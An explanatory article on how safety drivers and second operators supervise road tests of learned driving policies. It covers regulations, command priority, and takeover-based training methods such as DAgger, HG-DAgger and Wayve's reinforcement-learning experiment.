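# Safety drivers and remote operators in road tests of learned driving policies

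## Who supervises a prototype vehicle that drives itself?

A prototype self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together can steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic. Its developers do not yet know how often the ADS will fail, so they test it in simulation and on closed sites before taking it onto public roads. On public roads, a safety driver usually sits at the wheel, watches the traffic and takes over to prevent harm. Some developers later remove the safety driver and rely on staff outside the vehicle. Closed sites, supervised road tests and driverless services expose the software to different hazards, so applying a result from one to another requires justification.

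Supervised vehicles also carry paying passengers. On 3 September 2026 the British company Wayve, whose software learns to drive from data, and the ride-hailing company Uber opened a service in London with a supervisor behind the wheel of every car. Two days earlier, during a demonstration for journalists, an operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*.

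### A test run from preparation to debrief

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary guide from an industry group, describes a supervised road test step by step. Preparation starts about an hour and a half before the vehicle moves, according to a safety engineer at Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks. Support staff confirm that new software has passed its checks and collect the logs of earlier runs. The crew walks round the vehicle and inspects its tyres, lights, batteries and sensors. A manager then briefs them on the route, the weather, the known limitations of the automated driving system and any changes engineers have made to it since the crew's last run. If the crew, the vehicle or the trip changes, the preparation starts again.

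For early-stage testing, the consortium recommends at least two people on board. The safety driver sits in the driver's seat, and a co-driver sits alongside with a laptop, monitoring the computing system and annotating the drive. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) described this pairing as typical. At Kodiak AI, another truck developer, the co-driver also tells the safety driver what the software is about to do. For closed sites, the University of Illinois' *Vehicle Safety Procedures* add a look-out to the safety driver and the experimenter. The safety driver shouts "ready", and the look-out inspects the surroundings and answers "clear" or "wait". The safety driver waits for a clear signal before calling "moving" and letting the experimenter start automated control.

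On the road, the safety driver switches on the ADS and keeps watching. The consortium's guide rules out personal phones for both crew members while the ADS drives, limits conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle, and suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of ADS operation. It also recommends equipment that monitors the safety driver's attention. If the vehicle nears a crossing and does not slow for a pedestrian, the safety driver brakes and automated control ends. The safety driver must then also steer, signal and check the mirrors, as an ordinary driver would. The co-driver notes what happened. Once the situation is calm again, the safety driver can hand control back to the ADS.

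Meanwhile the vehicle keeps its own record. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the British government's guidance for trials, recommends that recorders log at least ten times a second:

- the software version and whether the vehicle is in manual or automated mode;
- speed, acceleration, position, and steering and braking commands;
- sensor data on nearby road users;
- any remote command that affects the vehicle's movement;
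- each intervention by the safety driver, with its time.

The November 2023 edition of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) suggests recording fifty readings a second for an incident, from 30 seconds before it to 15 seconds after. At a minimum, investigators should be able to establish who or what was controlling the vehicle. The document's update history lists a revision on 24 June 2026 that simplified and clarified the safety driver requirements.

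After the run, the crew meets with the engineers to review whether the test met its objectives, log faults in the automated driving system for investigation, and document every unplanned intervention and its outcome. A separate team reviews situations that nobody had encountered before. Newly found limitations are added to the next shift's briefing.

### Hand-written rules and learned policies

Inside the ADS, some component has to turn what the vehicle senses into movement. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, define a driving policy as a mapping φ: s → a, where s stands for observations of the traffic and a for actions, namely acceleration and steering angle. Engineers can write the mapping by hand. A simple rule for following another car sets

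acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that the engineer picks. Anyone can read this rule and calculate what the car will do at a gap of ten metres. The drawback, as Di and Shi point out, is that car-following and lane-changing usually need separate models, and a model with a handful of parameters may generalise poorly to traffic in which everyone reacts to everyone else.

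A learned driving policy replaces the formula with a model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by training. In imitation learning, developers record what human drivers saw and did. The network predicts an action for each recorded scene, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the human's action. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions and receives a numerical reward, for example for distance covered without a mistake, and the algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. On a real road, somebody has to step in when the software makes a mistake. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes Wayve's first demonstration, a reinforcement learning system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage while a safety driver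 occasionally corrected it. With under 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge, the company's model could soon drive round the block. This showed that the approach could work but did not provide a failure rate.

Both methods leave the people outside with little to inspect. Nobody has written down when the car should yield to a cyclist, so nobody can look the rule up and find it wrong. The network also returns a steering angle for any input at all, including a scene unlike anything in its training data, and it need not give any sign that the scene is unfamiliar. A policy that has managed a junction many times may mishandle it in low sun. (The contrast with hand-written software is one of degree, since thousands of interacting rules can surprise their authors too.)

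The Department for Transport wants the safety driver to monitor both the road and the vehicle's systems, and to be ready to resume control even without a takeover demand from the system. At Kodiak AI, a co-driver reads out the planned manoeuvre, which gives the safety driver some notice, but a person still has to judge in time whether the manoeuvre is safe.

### Who can command the vehicle

A vehicle needs drive-by-wire equipment before software can drive it. A computer sends an electronic message specifying, for example, a steering angle or a braking force, and motors and valves in the vehicle carry it out. Test vehicles commonly keep their ordinary wheel and pedals, and the interface drops the computer's commands when it detects the safety driver's foot on the brake or force on the wheel. Because the commands are electronic messages, they can also come from sources other than the ADS, such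 as a second steering wheel in the cabin or, over a mobile network, an office in another city. Developers have to decide in advance whose commands take priority.

| Role | Place | Controls | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | The vehicle's own wheel, pedals and gear selector | Can override the ADS at any moment; drives after a takeover |
| Second operator who assists (co-driver) | Usually the passenger seat | Laptop, no driving controls | Warns the safety driver and logs events |
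| Second operator who drives | In the vehicle or close to it | Auxiliary controls: a separate wheel, pedals, joystick or button | Replaces the policy's commands; the safety driver can override |
| Remote driver | Outside the vehicle | Wheel, pedals or joystick on a data link | Steers, brakes and accelerates in real time |
| Remote assistant | Outside the vehicle | Screens and software tools | Answers questions or suggests a path; the ADS keeps driving |
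| Remote monitor | Outside the vehicle | Screens | Watches and raises the alarm |

A second operator who drives is less common than a co-driver with a laptop, but researchers at Stanford University had a second operator drive in a two-person experiment with a policy still in training.

Regulators define these roles differently. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of a set of rules adopted in April 2026, a test driver sits in the driver's seat and can take over immediately. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant never drives the vehicle, but gives it information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. The British Department for Transport's guidance is less strict about location and accepts a safety driver or "safety operator" outside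 the vehicle, provided that this person can resume control.

Remote monitoring is the hardest role to define. In March 2022 the British standards body BSI defined remote driving as the real-time performance of the driving task from beyond line of sight. BSI (2023) widened the definition to cover any one of steering, braking, releasing a brake, accelerating, or watching the driving environment "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under that definition, a person at a screen with a hand on a stop button is driving even if they never press it, while a colleague who only follows battery levels and trip progress is not.

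### How automated control ends

A takeover occurs when a person takes control from the ADS. A disengagement is any end of automated control during a test, for any reason, including when the system switches itself off. Usage of "disengagement" varies, which matters when comparing companies. An earlier California regulation, quoted by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, counted only cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Colloquially, people also count the planned end of a test or a driver's rest break. The consortium abandoned the word as too ambiguous.

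An automated driving system (ADS) controls the vehicle only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which developers designed it. Kodiak AI's ODD is the highway, so its safety drivers drive the truck everywhere else.

If nobody takes over, the vehicle may still be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The California DMV defines the resulting minimal risk condition as stable and stopped. The Department for Transport also allows slowing down or moving to a safe harbour, and wants the vehicle to be able to perform such a manoeuvre when a safety driver does not respond to a takeover demand. The manoeuvre protects people only if the vehicle detects the problem. If a policy steers towards the wrong lane with high confidence, the vehicle may neither demand a takeover nor stop, which leaves the safety driver as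 the only protection.

### Test vehicles and driver assistance

A customer using driver assistance can look exactly like a safety driver, because both sit behind a wheel that turns by itself. The engineering body SAE International distinguishes them by what developers intend the system to do. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the human does part of the driving and supervises the rest, even in the finished product. At Levels 3 to 5, the automated driving system does all the driving while it is on, though at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. SAE's guidance on road tests, J3018, covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 and excludes driver assistance.

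The California DMV states that having a person monitor a vehicle and stand ready to take over has no bearing on whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle, so a safety driver does not turn a prototype into a driver-assistance system. Under the consortium's guide, a safety driver has held a licence for at least three years, passed a drug screen and practised on a closed course where instructors deliberately introduced faults. A customer using driver assistance has probably done none of this, so figures on how attentively customers supervise their cars are weak evidence about safety drivers, and vice versa.

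The presence of passengers doesn't show whether a vehicle is still being tested either. In California, members of the public may ride in a test vehicle only if they ride for free and the manufacturer receives no payment for the ride, but passengers in Wayve's supervised vehicles in London pay the normal Uber fare.

### Preventing harm and producing data

Developers put people in test vehicles to prevent harm, and often the same people also assess how the policy behaves, which is the purpose of the tests. In Wayve's advertisement for a *Vehicle Safety Operator*, the duties include responding to all hazards, evaluating the software during tests, and supplying examples of real driving for its training.

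A safety driver's two jobs, preventing crashes and testing the policy, conflict in the seconds before a takeover. If the driver brakes early, there is more room to avoid a crash, but the engineers never learn whether the policy would have braked by itself. Waiting another second would tell them more but leave less room to recover if the policy doesn't brake. Axios reported that drivers typically intervene because they judge a situation tricky, not because the system has failed outright. A log of takeovers therefore partly reflects how cautious the driver was, and a policy can appear to improve because a less cautious crew took the shift.

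Companies have responded by putting safety first. Argo AI, which was developing self-driving technology for Ford, had a "no heroes" policy. Its president, Peter Rander, told Axios that drivers had to learn not to give the car too much margin, although the company wanted it to gather experience. At Torc, a run that ends safely counts as a success even if the team doesn't get all the data it wanted. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium goes further and makes safe operation the safety driver's sole responsibility, which is a good reason to have a co-driver take notes. These policies don't remove the conflict, because the safety driver alone still decides how long to wait before taking over. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023) notes that most research on people and automated vehicles relies on laboratories or short observation, so outsiders know little about how drivers make that decision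 day after day.

Supervised driving also gives companies a track record to show regulators and the public. Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice president of operations, says in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) that supervised rides let the company build a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, for when it removes the drivers. However, safety drivers contribute to that record, so a month without a collision may be due as much to their braking as to the driving policy.

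## How does a second operator take control from a policy in training?

Developers can ease the conflict between preventing crashes and testing the policy by having a second person teach it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) did this in a real car in *HG-DAgger*, which addresses a weakness of imitation learning. A safety driver monitored the vehicle while another driver corrected the policy through an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals.

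### Why a policy that only copies drifts off course

A policy trained on recorded human driving learns only from situations that human drivers get into. Good drivers keep to their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car halfway off the road. If the policy makes a small steering error, the car reaches a position for which the policy has few examples. The policy then makes a larger error, and the car drifts further.

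*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and at each step the policy has a probability ε of choosing the wrong action in situations the expert would meet. A first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the policy then gets all the remaining steps wrong. The expected number of extra mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. A hypothetical policy that makes ten decisions a second has 600 steps in a minute. If it errs once in 10,000 steps, it makes 0.06 mistakes a minute on average when errors don't compound, compared with a worst-case bound of 36.

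More recordings of good driving may not improve a policy. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart round a floating track in a racing game and trained a controller on the recordings. Training on more laps didn't make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were very similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

An algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, has an expert correct the policy during training. The expert drives first, and the computer trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then drives and makes its own mistakes, while the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches. The computer adds these situations and the expert's actions to the existing data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the cycle. With one lap of training per round, DAgger had produced a policy after 15 rounds that never fell off the track.

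Ross and colleagues also proved that, with enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of roughly u × T × ε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². The expert cannot recover from a swerve into a parked car, so in that case u is large and the guarantee is weak. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the bound holds only if some policy can achieve a low error in the situations that come up.

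### Why the coin toss is hard on a human

In DAgger's later rounds, Ross and colleagues allow the expert and the policy to share control of the vehicle. At each step, the vehicle executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action with probability 1 − β. This mixing is optional, and in their experiments the simplest version, in which the expert drives only in the first round, often performed best. Their experts were a human playing a kart game and a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. After a fall, the kart game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

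Kelly and colleagues argue that neither version suits a person steering a real car. With β at zero, the wheel has no effect on the car, and people steer badly when they can't feel the result. With β above zero, the person controls the car at some steps but not at others. In their comparison, they started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round it was 0.44 and the person controlled the car at fewer than half of the steps.

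This can feel to the person at the wheel like actuator lag, a delay between turning the wheel and the car responding. People tend to respond by turning further, so the car overshoots and they correct the other way, a pattern that aviation researchers call pilot-induced oscillation. The computer records these exaggerated movements as examples of correct driving. In simulation, DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that deteriorating labels were responsible, but this remains a hypothesis because a falling β also changes which situations the policy meets.

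Another option is to collect the labels afterwards. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an earlier quadrotor project in which a person labelled a slowed-down video after each flight. Slowing the video improved the labels, but the person never had direct control of the aircraft, so they could not prevent a crash.

### The human-gated loop

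HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, replaces the coin toss with the expert's judgement. In the car, one cycle of training went as follows:

1. The policy drove, and the expert watched for it to enter an unsafe situation.
2. The expert turned the auxiliary wheel to take control. From then on the policy had no influence on the car.
3. The computer logged how uncertain the policy was at the moment of the takeover. It then recorded the expert's actions, paired with what the policy's sensors reported, for as long as the expert drove.
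4. The expert steered back to a safe and stable position and pressed a button to return control to the policy.
5. At the end of the round, the computer added the recovery actions to all the earlier labels and trained the next policy.

Kelly and colleagues write the rule for who drives as

π(x) = g(x) × π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) × π_N(o)

where x is the full state of the car and its surroundings, π_H is the human's action and π_N is the action of the policy in training, which they call the novice. The gate g is 1 if the human judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the policy asks for 2 degrees of left steering and the human for 10, the car receives either 2 or 10 and never an average. The novice gets o instead of x because its sensors report only part of what the human can see.

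The computer saves the expert's actions as labels only while g is 1. These recovery actions are examples of how to get out of trouble, which ordinary recordings lack. The method therefore requires little effort from the expert, but it learns nothing directly from the stretches in which the policy drove acceptably, whereas DAgger collects a label at every step.

The method depends on the expert recognising danger in time. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable wherever a person can't quickly identify an unsafe situation and react to it. How quickly a person can do that in a moving car is a separate question.

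### Measuring the policy's doubt

The takeovers also produce an estimate of where the policy is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues built the policy as an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in situations that the training data cover poorly. "Doubt" is the name Kelly and colleagues give to the size of the disagreement:

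doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ is the variance of the proposed steering angles and v₂ the variance of the proposed speeds. Suppose three networks propose 3, 5 and 7 degrees of steering, which has a variance of 4, and speeds of 3, 3 and 6 metres per second, which has a variance of 3. The doubt is √(16 + 9) = 5. The figure depends on the units, so it means something only in comparison with other values from the same system.

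The computer logs a doubt value at each takeover and sets the safety threshold to the average of the last quarter of those values. If the log holds 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4, in that order, the last quarter is 5 and 4, so the threshold is 4.5 and a situation with a doubt of 5 counts as unsafe. An average over all eight values would be about 6.6, and the same situation would count as safe. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter because the policies interrupted by those takeovers most resemble the finished one.

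The threshold was tested in simulation by starting the finished policy in positions on either side of it. All the positions were difficult, with the next obstacle in each lane less than 8 metres ahead. From positions below the threshold, the policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. From positions above it, the policy had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre, and each departure lasted about twice as long. The threshold therefore separated riskier situations from less risky ones, but the policy was still far from safe below it, even allowing for the difficult starts.

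During these experiments the threshold never switched control. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a future system could use it to hand over to a more cautious controller. Such a system could fail to hand over when networks trained on the same data agree on the same wrong action. It could also fail to do so in familiar situations, which can still be hard, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger*. A robot may have seen a narrow gap many times and still need more precision there than it has learned.

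### The trial in a real car

Kelly and colleagues used an MG-GS car equipped with lidar (a laser sensor) and precise positioning. The car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. It physically moved, but the road and the stationary cars were simulated. The computer placed a 1.5-metre-wide obstacle in a randomly chosen lane every 30 metres, give or take 5. Each lane was 3 metres wide.

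The policy received seven numbers: the car's distance from the middle of the road, its heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. This is far easier than driving from camera images, because the policy didn't have to recognise anything.

Kelly and colleagues compared behavioural cloning (plain copying of an expert's driving), DAgger and HG-DAgger. All three methods started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels of the expert's driving, and then went through five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In HG-DAgger's last round, the expert supplied fewer labels because the policy needed so little correction.

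Kelly and colleagues then tested the finished policies in the car on the same five random obstacle layouts. The results cover the first 5,000 samples from each policy. A road departure means the car's centre of mass left the simulated road. The last column shows how much the policy's pattern of steering angles differed from the human's.

| Method | Collisions with simulated cars | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
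|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The published rates imply that the cloning and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove as far and had the same collision rate of one per kilometre, it would have finished without a collision about 37% of the time. The collision counts are therefore almost no evidence about which method is best. The cloning policy had six road departures and the HG-DAgger policy had none, which is stronger evidence that HG-DAgger is better than cloning, though several of the six could have come from one difficult layout. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and present the result as a reason for further trials on real vehicles.

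The simulations support the same ranking with more data. Over eight layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster than the other two methods and improved more steadily.

Kelly and colleagues call the location a test area and do not claim to have used a public road. They had to halt some runs because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. The experiment is best classed as a supervised trial with simulated traffic in a place that real people could enter.

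### What each person could see

The second driver could see the simulated road and obstacles. Hitting a simulated obstacle damaged nothing, so the driver could let the policy get close to failure and record a recovery from a very bad position. A lone safety driver among real parked cars would have to intervene earlier, so the policy would get fewer examples of the positions where it most needs help.

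The safety driver guarded against real hazards, such as a pedestrian in the test area. None of the seven numbers in the policy's input represented pedestrians, so the policy could not have reacted to one. A recording of someone braking for a pedestrian would have been a bad training example, because it would have paired an input that showed an open road with an expert's decision to stop. Separate controls make it easy to keep such emergency stops out of the training data.

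The drawback of this arrangement is that the safety driver has to tolerate strange behaviour. Someone looking only at the tarmac sees a car swerve across an empty space and can't tell a correct manoeuvre round a simulated car from a mistake. Odd behaviour, usually an early sign of trouble, becomes a much less reliable warning. The safety driver needs a simpler rule that doesn't depend on the simulated scene, such as taking over whenever a person enters the area or the car approaches the area's physical boundary.

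### Whose command should win?

Kelly and colleagues explain how the second driver took control from the policy but not how the safety driver's override took precedence over the auxiliary controls. The common kind of interface drops electronic commands when the safety driver brakes or turns the wheel, which would let the safety driver override both the second driver and the policy. Whether the MG-GS worked this way is not clear from their description.

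The order below is an analysis of what a two-person test needs, and not an account of their car.

| Rank | Source of commands | Can override | How control passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety driver, through the car's own wheel and pedals or a stop switch | Everyone and everything else | Only the safety driver can re-enable electronic commands |
| 2 | Automatic limits on speed, steering and position | Second operator and policy | The limits stay active throughout |
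| 3 | Second operator, through auxiliary controls | Policy | The second operator presses a button |
| 4 | Policy | Nothing | Not applicable |

The safety driver's input overrides the second operator's because only the safety driver is assigned to watch for real hazards. For example, the second operator might be steering around a simulated car when a child runs into the test area and the safety driver brakes. If the system obeyed the most recent input, the second operator's next movement of the auxiliary wheel would take control back from the safety driver. The safety driver's takeover must therefore last until the safety driver ends it.

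Production cars already have both temporary and lasting overrides. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed-control function with a different rule for each pedal. Pressing the accelerator overrides the function only until the driver releases it, while pressing the brake switches the function off until the driver turns it on again. In a two-person test, the brake rule suits the safety driver. Overrides from the auxiliary wheel in Kelly and colleagues' car also lasted, since the expert kept control until pressing the button.

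Letting automatic limits override the second operator is more debatable. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) combined DAgger with software that checked the policy's commands on a physical vehicle and replaced any that would have taken the vehicle off the track. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round of training. Such a filter could also help when a second operator who is looking at a simulated road doesn't notice a real kerb. But a filter that has the car's position wrong might block a correct manoeuvre. This risk seems acceptable only if the safety driver can override the filter.

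If the auxiliary controls lose their connection while the second operator is driving, a controlled stop is a better default than returning control to the policy, because the operator probably took over to correct a mistake the policy was making. The system should also alert the safety driver to what has happened. Both people need to know at all times who is driving, or each may assume that the other has control.

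Some researchers prefer to blend commands instead of ranking them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, work in the CARLA driving simulator, where a person at a keyboard corrects a driving policy. During data collection the person's actions replace the policy's. The finished system then combines the original policy with a second model that has learned from the person's corrections:

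command = P × learned human action + (1 − P) × policy action

where P is the estimated probability that a takeover is needed. In one of their examples the policy steered at −0.16 and the human at −0.34, so a P of 0.5 would give −0.25. Blending avoids sudden changes and works well when both sources want to turn the same way. If one wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average goes straight into it. For a test with a live safety driver this is a strong argument for exclusive control, whatever the finished software does.

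### Taking control without a jolt

Even with a clear ranking, the transfer can go wrong because an auxiliary steering wheel, unlike an ordinary one, need not match the position of the front wheels. Suppose the policy is steering 10 degrees to the left while the auxiliary wheel is centred. When the second operator takes over, the steering command jumps to nearly zero and the car straightens abruptly. Kelly and colleagues do not describe how their auxiliary wheel handled this.

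Robotics researchers have tried two solutions. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), on a clothes-folding robot, motors keep the operator's control arms aligned with the robot's arms while the policy works, so the operator can grab them in mid-movement without a jump. A motorised auxiliary wheel could follow the car's steering in the same way. In *PAKT* (2026), the policy pauses when the operator holds down a button, and the system takes the robot's current position as its new starting point without moving the operator's device. This reduces the jump but does not guarantee a limit on the force. A car using this method would also need a way to realign the wheel afterwards, since a driver expects a centred wheel to mean straight ahead.

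A rough transfer also affects the training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applied HG-DAgger across several robots and filtered out some of the actions around each switch to human control, because operators hesitate or adjust abruptly there. Kelly and colleagues describe no such filter, so their policy may have learned from the awkward start of each takeover as well as from the recovery.

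### Later arrangements

Two recent projects on real vehicles give both jobs to one person. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The driver could take over with a button or the vehicle's steering wheel and pedals, and the paper describes no second operator. Training took 100,000 steps at ten steps a second. Takeovers were frequent at first, then became rarer. They increased again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic, and then decreased. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the training route without help.

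For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from supervised production vehicles in three Chinese cities. They note that drivers may intervene too late, or when the policy's plan was reasonable, so takeovers on the road are imperfect training examples. Kelly and colleagues' second operator faced less pressure because the obstacles were simulated.

Another training method has also outperformed HG-DAgger. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with their own method, which learns from the policy's driving between takeovers as well as from the human's. The HG-DAgger policy reached its destination in 30% of test runs, against 83% for theirs, even though HG-DAgger used more than twice as much human driving. A policy trained by behavioural cloning never reached the destination. Li and colleagues report no margin of error for HG-DAgger,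 but the gap is wide.

Some research testbeds still use separate controls. In *From Optimizable to Interactable* (2026), a person at a driving simulator with its own wheel and pedals controls a physical vehicle while looking at a virtual scene. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a similar setup with a miniature physical environment. Both place a human driver in mixed real and virtual traffic, as Kelly and colleagues did. But a miniature vehicle can't injure anyone, so a testbed of that size provides little evidence about the safety driver's role.

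Another drawback of human gating is that the second operator must watch the policy continuously. Hoque and colleagues instead built a system that calls a person when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failure. It hands control back only after the estimated risk falls below a second, lower limit. The gap between the two limits keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task, the system improved both the robots' performance and the people's.

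The approach may transfer poorly to driving. In simulated driving tests in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), Hoque and colleagues' method often requested takeovers even on straight roads, while a newer method requested them only near traffic cones and roadblocks. Trained neural networks stood in for the human experts, so the results don't show how a person would cope with the requests.

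*UniIntervene++* (2026), which concerns robots, gives the second operator's work to a learned agent that decides when to interrupt the policy, which correction to apply and when to return control. A human outside that loop can still take over as a safety backstop, much like the safety driver in Kelly and colleagues' car.

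## What happens when a safety driver's takeovers become training data?

When a safety driver's takeovers are used as training data, the actions that keep the car safe also teach the policy. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, compare this person to a driving instructor, who supervises a learner, takes control in dangerous situations and demonstrates the correct action. An instructor can explain afterwards why they took over, but a training algorithm usually receives only the time of the takeover and the movements before and after it, so developers have to decide what a takeover means.

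HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy what the human does after taking over and ignores the policy's mistake, while Wayve's first experiment used the takeover only as a sign of failure.

### Distance driven as a reward

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a neural network with random initial weights in control of a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric vehicle. The network's only task was to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy received the image from one forward-facing camera, the vehicle's speed and its steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. It had no map and no measurement of the vehicle's position in the lane.

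During each training episode, random noise was added to the policy's commands to make it try different actions. If the car left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over. Braking, steering, pressing the accelerator, switching the mode or hitting the emergency stop ended both automated control and the episode. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The safety driver then spent about ten seconds moving the car back to the middle of the lane, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds improving the policy.

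The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. Speed added up over time gives distance, so the policy earned more by driving further before a takeover. A second network, called the critic, learned to estimate how much reward would follow an action. Its training target was

value of an action = reward + 0.9 × (1 − d) × value of the next action

where d is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. The factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 2 at every step. If no takeover is coming, the value settles at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. If the safety driver takes over immediately after an action, d is 1 and the value is only 2. The action before that one is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the one before that 5.42, so the blame fades over the preceding steps. Training then shifted the policy towards actions with higher values.

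A takeover needed no separate penalty because it cut off all future reward. Training did not use the safety driver's own steering, so the policy could learn from a takeover that it had gone wrong, but had to learn by trial and error what to do instead.

Some takeovers had nothing to do with the policy's driving. For example, the safety driver occasionally had to stop the test because other drivers wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues gave the safety driver an "undo" command for these cases, which discarded the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. Without this command, training would have penalized the policy when another car arrived.

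The random noise made the safety driver's job harder. Larger and more persistent noise exposed the policy to more situations but was harder for the driver to anticipate, so Kendall and colleagues had to balance the noise's usefulness against the driver's comfort.

They compared the learned policies with two simple alternatives on the same road, and published the best result for each:

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Disengagements in the test |
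|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

The most successful policy learned to drive from camera images that another network had reduced to short lists of numbers. After driving less than 250 metres in training, it completed the whole 250-metre road. The experiment showed that takeovers alone can teach a car to follow a lane at very low speed. The best result on one short road is weak evidence of how reliably the method works, and the task included no junctions or traffic.

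Kendall and colleagues note that the training signal weakens as the policy improves, because takeovers become rarer. A policy that needs help every 20 metres produces about 12 takeovers on a 250-metre road, while one that needs help every 1,000 kilometres could drive for days without any. The reward also doesn't depend on reaching a destination, so a policy could get more reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn across traffic in Britain, than by learning to perform them.

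### Learning from both actions

Huang and colleagues point out that stopping and resetting the car after every mistake is also impractical in traffic. H-DSAC, which Li and colleagues tested at Tianjin University, does not divide training into episodes. The driver corrects the vehicle and hands control back, and the drive continues.

During a takeover, the computer stores both the human's action and the action the policy proposed in the same situation. Training moves the estimated value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the policy's action towards −1. It uses no reward for speed or distance.

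The method also learns from the driving between takeovers. The value of an ordinary action depends on the value of the action the policy would choose next, multiplied by a discount factor. This example uses a discount factor of 0.9 and omits a term that encourages the policy to vary its actions. If an action leads to a situation where the policy would still choose something the human rejected, which has a value of −1, its own value is 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. The action before it has a value of −0.81. A single takeover can therefore discourage the choices that led up to it, which copying the human's correction cannot do.

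Other software detected obstacles with lidar and converted them into 240 distance measurements for the policy, which did not have to interpret raw camera images. The policy also received the vehicle's speed, its heading and distance from the lane centre, the next 30 checkpoints on the route, and instructions such as "turn left". The policy controlled acceleration and steering. Li and colleagues do not state how fast the vehicle drove, so it is hard to judge how much time the supervising driver had to react.

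The vehicle stopped needing takeovers on the training route after 80,000 steps, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes of driving. The paper says the full 100,000 steps took about two hours, but at that rate they would take nearly 2 hours and 50 minutes. Takeovers rose temporarily when the traffic became more complex, which shows that a low takeover rate applies to a particular route and traffic conditions and can rise again when either changes.

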